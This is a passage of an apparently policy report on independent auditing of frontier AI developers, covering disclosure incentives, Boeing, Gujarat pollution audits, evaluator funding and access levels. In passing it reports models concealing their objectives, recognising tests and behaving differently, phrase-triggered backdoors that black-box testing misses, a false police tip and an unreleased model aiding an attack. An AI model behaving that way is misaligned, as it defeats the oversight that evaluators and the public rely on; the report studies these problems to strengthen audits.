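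It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a good result. A high score for hacking may attract a security company and alarm a regulator. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) analyzes companies that are unsure what their audience wants. Some stay silent because that makes their payoff depend less on how the audience reacts. In the model, companies also disclose less when the rules require all disclosure to be public. This is an argument for letting developers report some results to a government privately.

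Buyers must also be willing to pay for any improvement in quality. A hospital that buys a coding assistant gains little from safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to make a weapon. The people those safeguards protect may not be customers, so they cannot penalize a developer that withholds information by buying from a competitor.

Finally, buyers have to be suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the participants who had to interpret the silence were not suspicious enough of it unless they got repeated feedback. Few people will get such feedback about catastrophic risks.

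A damaging result may also hurt the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicize the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful.

Requiring disclosure can work where unraveling fails. After Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in the late 1990s, Jin and Leslie found that customers responded more strongly to hygiene and that fewer people went to the hospital with food-borne illnesses. The grades would not have had these effects if customers could already infer a restaurant's hygiene from its silence.

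A disclosure rule can also backfire, because a company that must publish everything it finds may look less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. A law that punished companies for what they found in searches like Anthropic's review of its transcripts, without requiring those searches, would discourage further searches.

A developer can choose not to withhold bad results, but even an honest developer cannot prove that it has withheld none. An outside evaluator could largely solve this problem if it could read the developer's records and choose which ones to read.

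### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation regulators have relied a good deal on manufacturers' own assurances, although Williams and Scurrell offer aviation as an industry that rejects them. Manufacturers help certify their own aircraft under a program that Congress mandated, as Good Morning America explained in its coverage of the 737 MAX. Boeing employees called authorized representatives check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

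The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces both crashes partly to MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Three of the four candidate causes appear in the committee's account. Boeing was under pressure from its rival Airbus, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. Boeing also influenced the standard that applied to its own software. It did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. In 2013, an authorized representative agreed to a plan not to emphasize MCAS as a new function, because emphasizing it could mean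 "a greater certification and training impact".

Boeing also had an unfavorable test result that the FAA did not see. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required Boeing to share it.

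The case is useful for the definition because some of the staff seem to have been honest and skilled. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and faulty sensor data, two problems that became central to both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA. In a company survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure".

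The FAA did not make up for these failures. Its managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts on some design issues, on the 787 and other aircraft, so an outside body can share a company's priorities. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the rules. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the plane "compliant and not safe", so an auditor who checked only for compliance might have passed it.

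The comparison with Boeing has limits. Boeing's representatives acted for a regulator, which had detailed standards, had to certify the plane before airlines could use it, and could ground it afterward. American frontier developers mostly apply their own standards and decide on their own releases, so on this point their conflict of interest is worse. Another difference is that the crashes left wreckage and flight data, while investigators may struggle to trace a cyberattack or a weapon back to a particular model.

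The committee also studied this plane because it had crashed. The case shows how delegated certification can fail, but not how often it does, and manufacturers have helped certify many planes that fly safely.

### The case for self-assessment

The company that trained a model is best placed to test it. Google needed its own training records to discover the effect of its accidental penalty, and OpenAI's experts had far more time with Astra than Apollo Research did. If outsiders did all the testing without such records and with so much less time, they would produce worse evidence. Some participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted developers to produce at least the baseline models of risk, which outsiders could then validate, challenge or extend using independent information.

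Developers also have a lot to lose, since a disaster might destroy most of a company's business. In the hypothetical example, a developer that expected an incident to cost it more than $25 billion would choose to wait. But the threat of loss deters only people who believe the danger is real. Boeing's plane had been grounded for 18 months when the committee reported, and the possibility of such a loss had not made the company fix MCAS in time.

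Some companies also have internal restraints. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. In the hypothetical example, directors who counted everyone's losses in full would have waited, but the duty does not specify how much weight each interest gets. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

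The best evidence for self-assessment is the damaging information that developers have published, such as Google's accidental penalty and Claude's false police tip. According to Nolan, Anthropic also told prospective shareholders in its filing that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

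These disclosures show that developers publish some of their bad news, but not how much they keep private. If Anthropic published ten serious findings, outsiders could not tell whether it had found ten or a hundred.

Some weaknesses of self-assessment come from the immaturity of evaluation science, which also limits outside evaluators. If Anthropic's testers can't detect a model's hidden objectives, METR's may not be able to either, and METR has already run short of tasks hard enough for the best models. An independent evaluator with poor tests could do harm if its approval made people more confident than the evidence justified. For these weaknesses, funding better tests would help more than changing who runs them.

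This argument strongly supports keeping developers' own testing, but it only weakly supports excluding outsiders, who could add to that testing instead of replacing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes independent evaluators working with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The chief executives of frontier AI companies have recently committed to hosting such evaluators. Embedded evaluators could combine much of an employee's knowledge with an outsider's freedom to report bad news. But they would not change who bears the harm from a disaster, or how many customers a developer loses by delaying a release.

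### Which weaknesses an outside evaluator would cure

The table assumes a competent evaluator that has no conflicts of interest, can read the developer's records, can publish its findings, and has no power over the release.

| Weakness | Main cause | Structural? | Would an outside evaluator cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model when waiting would be better for everyone | Others bear much of the harm | Yes, if the developer counts only its own losses | No; this takes greater liability or a power to delay |
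| Shortening tests or dropping a promise to pause | Rivals punish delay | Yes, while rivals are free to go ahead | No; this takes a rule that binds the rivals too |
| Choosing or changing thresholds to suit a release | The developer picks the yardstick | Yes | Only if someone else sets the standard |
| Being unable to prove that no bad results are missing | Only the developer sees all the results | Yes | Largely, if the evaluator chooses which records to read |
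| Publishing system cards late or without key details | Poor practice | No | Partly, but a deadline and a required format would be simpler |
| Overlooking harm to groups unlike the staff | Narrow hiring | No | Partly, if the evaluator brings the missing expertise |
| Failing to notice incidents in the company's own records | Poor monitoring | No | Partly, by searching again with different methods |
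| Lacking tests hard enough for the best models | Immature science | No | No, although more teams may produce more tests |

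## Who chooses, pays and oversees the evaluator

An evaluator can work outside a developer and still depend on it. Suppose the developer chooses the evaluator, pays it, decides whether to rehire it and can stop it from publishing. The evaluator may then lose its next contract if its report is harsh, but not if it is mild. It therefore shares the developer's interest in a favorable result, even if its staff are honest.

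An evaluator's need for access can create the same pressure even without payment. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected how it designed the process. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit option", which would let them withdraw without the public learning of it. The public report also omits some details that supported METR's key claims, without an explicit note that they are missing.

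### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that auditors report differently depending on how they are chosen, paid and overseen comes from a field experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

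Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons of the year and reported to the regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

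The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
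- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of those plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

The old system turned out to be largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but 59% of the re-checks were over the limit. The auditors' readings also clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention.

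| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False reports that a reading was within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the auditors' readings still clustered more than they should have. Better firms joining the new system can't fully explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one.

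About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, puts the fall at 28%. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group affect it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

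Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants responded to accurate reports when they expected the regulator to act on them.

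The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody re-checked them, and could still attract business through a reputation for leniency if auditors weren't assigned at random.

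Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the assignment.

Frontier AI would be harder to reform in this way. Two teams testing a model's hacking ability may disagree in good faith because one is better at eliciting it, whereas teams measuring the same chimney with the same instruments can expect similar numbers. Paying evaluators for accuracy could then reward them for copying the methods of whoever does the re-check. So few organizations can test a frontier model that random assignment would keep selecting the same ones, while Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Gujarat's plants were also required by law to submit an audit, but most outside testing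 of AI models still depends on an invitation from the developer.

### Accountants and credit raters

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

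The act did not change who hires the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. The researchers knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Overseeing auditors also doesn't guarantee that they find fraud. Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in bank balances probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for years, although Germany had a public authority that supervised auditors. A second auditor who asked the banks directly, in a re-check like those in Gujarat, might have exposed the shortfall earlier.

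Credit rating agencies usually earn their fees from the companies whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of such agencies. One compared two teams at the same agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex bundles of loans judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

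### How AI evaluators get their money

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's head, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to such donations if the employees were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR still gets a lot of free use of the companies' models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Its independence is also expensive because it has to compete with the companies for staff, as Barnes pointed out.

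Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organizations it works for to pay the market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from organizations Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on its evaluation. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts, but a developer that dislikes a report can still decline to buy another evaluation.

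In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a for-profit public benefit corporation because it doubted that a nonprofit could meet the demand for its work. Apollo Research (2026) said it had raised money from investors and was building a separate product business, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. It aimed to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so it could end up selling software to a developer whose models it also tests. Arthur Andersen had the same kind of conflict of interest when it sold consulting to Enron while auditing the company. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put Apollo's mission first.

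Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI is a think tank that wants to make outside audits universal. It is also working on auditing standards, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could gain business if audits became common, and employees of leading AI companies.

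A research group can also depend heavily on a single donor. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, and its *Support us* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Relying on a donor can compromise a group's independence, as relying on a developer can. An evaluator that raises money by warning of danger may also have a reason to exaggerate it.

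### Other ways to pay and appoint

Paying an evaluator and appointing it are separate powers, and a reform could change one without the other. If developers paid into a common fund but each still picked its own evaluator, evaluators would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

| Arrangement | Who could bend the result | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays and chooses | The developer, by hiring someone else next time | Long contracts, and limits on income from one client |
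| A levy on the industry | Large developers, if they control the fund | A board from outside the industry |
| Assignment by government | Officials who want to help or punish a company | Random assignment from a qualified pool |
| Insurers pay | Insurers, which may ignore harms they do not cover | Required cover for harm to outsiders |
| Philanthropy | Donors with strong views or shares in a developer | Many donors and public accounts |
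| State laboratories | The ministry that funds the laboratory | Publication, and a separate body to set the standard |

A levy could be small. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a moderately thorough audit, lasting several months, might cost $1 million or more. If ten developers each had two such audits a year at $1 million apiece, the total would be $20 million a year, about 0.015% of the money Anthropic alone has on hand.

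Limits on income from one client are harder to apply. Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If every client paid the same amount, an evaluator would need at least seven clients to stay within the 15% limit and ten to stay within the 10% limit. A group that tests only frontier models might not find that many developers, in which case it would have to take other work or get an exemption.

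Insurers seem well suited to pay for evaluations, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they have no financial stake in losses above their policy limits, and the worst AI disasters could exceed any policy on sale. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mostly with everyday risks from using AI systems, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers have also begun moving to exclude harm from AI altogether.

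Government-funded laboratories don't need a developer's money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors under Executive Order 14409. Their government contracts restrict outside work, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. The paper also criticizes the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it, since no outside expert could then catch a mistake. Research centers would only partly solve this problem, because the Department of Defense pays for them and may want to use the models they test.

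On present evidence, the best arrangement seems to combine a levy to fund evaluations, random assignment of evaluators by a public body, and re-checks by a second team. This comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, but nobody has tried it on frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any payment model until there is more research.

### Jobs, shares and the right to publish

An evaluator's staff can have conflicts of interest even if its funding creates none. Staff who hope to work at OpenAI may hesitate to embarrass it, and those who used to work there may still own its shares. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, a minimum time before a person can move between a company and its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want one for moves in both directions, along with public registers of financial ties.

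Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. As a compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company they audit, but other team members may if they disclose them. A recent employee could work on one narrow technical question without leading the audit.

The terms of an evaluator's contract are usually secret, as Brundage and colleagues noted, so readers of a published result often can't tell what the evaluator had to leave out. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI, SecureBio and other groups founded in December 2025, has a standard called AEF-1 to address this. Under the standard, evaluators should disclose financial dependence and limits on publication, choose their own methods, and refuse pay that depends on the result.

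An evaluator can have the right to publish without publishing everything at once. Developers have good reasons to correct factual errors and protect secrets, but they may use these reasons to soften a conclusion. METR sent companies a draft of its pilot report a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for approval. In another case, METR read the unredacted version of a developer's document so that it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. When a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do, which would save readers from having to interpret the refusal themselves.

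### Legal protection for testers

Testers acting in good faith can get into legal trouble. A developer whose share price falls after an unfavorable audit might sue the auditor, which usually has far less money. Auditors may therefore turn down the most dangerous models, where an outside check is most useful. Independent researchers who try to make a chatbot help with a weapon look like customers misusing it, so the developer may close their accounts or threaten legal action.

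Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbor" that would protect testers from lawsuits and account closures. To qualify, testers would have to follow agreed rules, report weaknesses responsibly and not misuse confidential information. Developers could offer much of this protection now by promising not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws.

The conditions should be set carefully because tests can hurt outsiders. AISI's test of Mythos 5 affected real people and organizations, though nobody had intended harm. Broad immunity could leave the victims of such a test with nobody to sue, so the proposal requires that the developer, the auditor or both remain liable.

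### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Accreditation would let outsiders identify competent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in fields such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do technical work on an audit under someone who had one.

A certificate shows what an auditor knows but not whether a particular audit was done well. The same proposal therefore includes a body, modeled on the PCAOB, that would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, much as the engineering colleges repeated auditors' work in Gujarat. The body would be private so that it could pay more than a government does, but a government would approve its standards.

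One objection is that too few people can do this work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes probably had a few hundred staff worldwide. Apollo had about 15 to 20 of them. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, who have many of the necessary skills, and partnering with accounting and security firms. They think this could supply enough people for basic audits of every frontier developer, but not for the most thorough audits. Requiring audits by law before there are enough auditors would encourage shallow work.

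Such a small profession is also easy to capture. Its members know one another, move between the same employers and share donors. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, has funded both METR and AVERI, for example. *Frontier AI Auditing* has many contributors who work for organizations that would gain money or influence from its recommendations. To guard against capture, the paper proposes an oversight board with many members from outside both industries, and with several governments able to appoint and remove them. Outsiders would make capture harder, but they would have to rely on insiders for technical advice.

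Audits can also become box-ticking exercises once developers know exactly which tests count, because they can prepare for those tests without making their models safer. A standard that takes years to update will miss new dangers. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals and letting auditors vary the methods. They concede that looser rules make it easier for a developer to seek out an auditor who will give a favorable opinion. Assigning auditors at random would reduce that problem, because developers could not choose their own.

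The same reasoning applies to competition between verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license competing private organizations to judge developers' safety. If developers choose among them, a verifier can win clients by being lenient. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for the licensing model and takes no corporate donations, replies that the government could revoke the license of a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field".

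That threat works well for frequent failures. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep a clean record for years. If each of its approvals carried a 1% chance of a disaster, it would have about an 82% chance of getting through 20 approvals without one. Having a second team repeat a random sample of its audits would expose it sooner, provided the verifier could not tell in advance which audits would be repeated.

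## What evaluators need to see and do, and for how long

Even an independent evaluator can miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or overstate one (a false positive) if it sees too little. Charnock and colleagues divide what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time, and argue that more of each reduces both kinds of error.

### Access to the model

Someone who tests a model only after its release has the same access as any customer. Filters block dangerous requests, so the tester can't tell whether the model is unable to help with a weapon or just not allowed to. Usage limits may also allow too few trials to show much.

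With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads its answers but cannot see its internal workings. Before release, a developer can expand this access by providing versions saved during training, a helpful-only variant, the raw chain of thought, and a switch that turns the safety filters off. The evaluator is then less likely to mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The main added risk is misuse, since a dishonest evaluator could ask the helpful-only variant for help with a cyberattack.

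But an evaluator can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. Suppose a model writes secure code unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a flaw. An evaluator who never types the phrase will not find this "backdoor". *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on queries alone, and Charnock and colleagues cite it for the finding that such black-box methods are unreliable at detecting backdoors and jailbreaks. Casper also co-wrote the Charnock and Brundage papers, so the three papers are not independent endorsements of deeper access.

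Evaluators with gray-box access can see some of the model's internals. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible token a probability and then picking one. Evaluators can read these probabilities, change how the model picks, and fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). If a little fine-tuning makes the model good at a dangerous task, the model probably already had much of the ability, and ordinary prompts had failed to bring it out.

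If a model would answer "yes" to a dangerous question once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can see the probabilities of its possible answers can read that rate from a single query instead of asking thousands of times. This works best for short answers, because a long task can unfold in too many ways to add up their probabilities. The same probabilities can help an outsider work out parts of the model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. A leak of the evaluator's notes on which safeguards failed would also help attackers.

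White-box access lets an evaluator work with the whole network. The evaluator can read and change the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and use gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. The evaluator can also write a custom loss function, the formula that training tries to minimize. These tools may reveal signs of deception inside a model whose written reasoning looks honest.

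White-box access also carries the greatest risk of theft, because it could help someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights, the numbers it learned in training. But evaluators don't need a copy of the weights, because they can work through an interface on the developer's servers or at the developer's offices. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. The evidence for the value of such access came mostly from open models, which anyone can download.

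### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator runs *n* independent trials and never sees the behavior it is looking for. If the true rate of the behavior is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

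The table applies this to a model that people use 10 million times a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

After 300 clean trials, the evaluator still can't rule out a behavior that would occur 100,000 times a day, though the true rate could be far below the bound, or zero.

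Trials also take time. If each one takes an hour and the evaluator can run 100 at once, 30,000 trials take 12.5 days. In three days, which is how long Apollo had with Astra, an evaluator could finish 7,200 trials, which would give a bound of about one in 2,400.

Even this bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. An evaluator that runs 30 prompts ten times each has 300 trials, but if the behavior depends almost entirely on the prompt, they provide little more information than 30 trials would, and the bound is about 10%. If the grading software detects only half of the bad answers, the bound doubles. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random, and one who finds a reliable jailbreak can use it every time.

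Models can also recognize some tests and behave differently in them, so clean test results may be misleading. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (Apollo Research and AVERI, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators should at least get access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. It also proposes parity, which means giving outside evaluators access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. For example, Anthropic suppressed internal signals of test recognition when it studied Claude Mythos Preview, and parity would allow outside evaluators to do the same.

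Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from this access. Still, a developer that needed a method to trust its own results would struggle to explain why outsiders don't need it. Parity, however, gives outsiders nothing extra when the developer's own testing is shallow.

### Information about the model

Evaluators can misread a result if they don't know how the developer set up the model. For example, the developer may forbid certain answers in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An evaluator who hasn't seen the prompt may wrongly conclude that the model is unable to give those answers.

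Charnock and colleagues class the system prompt under deployment configurations. Their other categories are training data, the developer's own evaluations, and safeguards. A list of the dual-use subjects in the training data (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) helps an evaluator decide which abilities to look for. Figures on how often a filter misses dangerous requests show where to attack it.

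The developer's own results can reveal a disagreement with the evaluator's findings, but their value depends on how much of them the evaluator sees. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, and METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With full transcripts, an evaluator could check whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the company had tested it badly.

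Disclosing more to evaluators also increases the amount of information that could leak. Competitors could copy a company's methods for choosing training data, and transcripts of biological tests might describe particular pathogens. Evaluators who work with several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Apollo, for example, says it has worked with all the frontier developers.

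### Time

Two evaluators, Apollo and AISI, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. Charnock and colleagues think that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses. Their minimum is 20 business days, a figure from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR had Claude Opus 5.5 for half that long.

A longer test takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so that after 20 days the evaluator has tested a version quite different from the one customers get.

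More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who is short on time can use token probabilities to get a precise result from fewer trials. But an evaluator with three days can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports, and documentation won't reveal a backdoor that the developer doesn't know about.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds of access into levels, each of which includes everything in the one before it. They designed the levels to give concrete meaning to the EU's requirement of "appropriate" access.

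| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries; training checkpoints; helpful-only variants; chain of thought; a switch for input and output filters | Unfiltered fine-tuning; choice of sampling algorithm; token probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits (raw token scores); fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the filters |
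| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; included dual-use topics; the model specification; subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the datasets; how the developer selected the data and protected safety |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Configurations that connect the model to tools and data; settings used when it runs | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent, including how it filters outside sources |
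| Developer's evaluations | Statements about the tests, including conflicting results, dangerous tendencies and elicitation methods | Detailed descriptions of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well the safeguards work |
| Safeguards | A list of safeguards; accuracy and performance figures; design of filters, monitors and refusals | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety datasets, including attack prompts; rules on employees' access |
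| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 were too brief to meet even AL1. However, the paper's definition of AL1 is flawed, because it describes evaluators as having too little time to design their own tests but gives them the same 20 days as evaluators at AL2.

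Developers had already provided parts of AL2 by January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards to attack and explained how those safeguards worked. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider AL2 clearly feasible. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the risks, since companies often accept outside assessments voluntarily. That is a weak argument for deeper access, because a company's willingness to undergo a week of black-box testing is little evidence that it would find white-box testing worthwhile.

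Developers describe outside testing more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, says outside assessments can "complement" the work of internal teams "where appropriate". Evaluators and developers could both accept this wording and still disagree about who decides when outside testing is appropriate.

### AEF-1 and later standards

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the evaluator must have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, this access should include the system prompt, facts about training, existing internal results and known weaknesses. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to too.

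How much access is "sufficient" depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in ordinary use may only need to query the model, while one checking for a hidden objective may need access to its internal activations. This flexibility keeps the standard from going out of date, but it also lets developers negotiate over how much access to give. Evaluators could limit this by specifying an access level in their contracts.

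*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) still cites version 1, so the standard seems to have changed little since December 2025.

Governments have since published their own guidance for outside evaluators. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the EU, completed its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It covers automated evaluations, in which software scores each answer without direct human judgment (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). The guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of agents, which are some of the most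 important work on frontier models.

### Looking at the whole company

An evaluator may describe one model correctly and still mislead people about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues give four ways this can happen:

- **The company has riskier models.** An auditor who had examined only OpenAI's public products in July 2026 would have missed the unreleased model that helped attack Hugging Face.
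- **The product changes around the model.** The company may give the same model a new tool or loosen a filter.
- **Safe parts combine into something unsafe.** A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still carry it out in pieces as an agent.
- **The weak point is elsewhere.** Strong protection of the public product is of little use if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded server.

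Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. Governance includes who can approve a release, how staff handle incidents, and whether people cut corners under pressure. An auditor might find a good written rule for releases and then learn from interviews that managers often make exceptions.

An audit of this kind takes more people and more kinds of expertise than a test of one model. Auditors must also judge a company's culture, and two competent auditors may disagree. But most of the recorded faults in developers' self-assessments, such as the transcripts that Anthropic's search missed, were faults in how a company worked, and an outsider could not have found them by querying a model.

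### Four levels of assurance

While the access levels describe what a developer gives an evaluator, Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit justifies and what the auditor still takes on trust.

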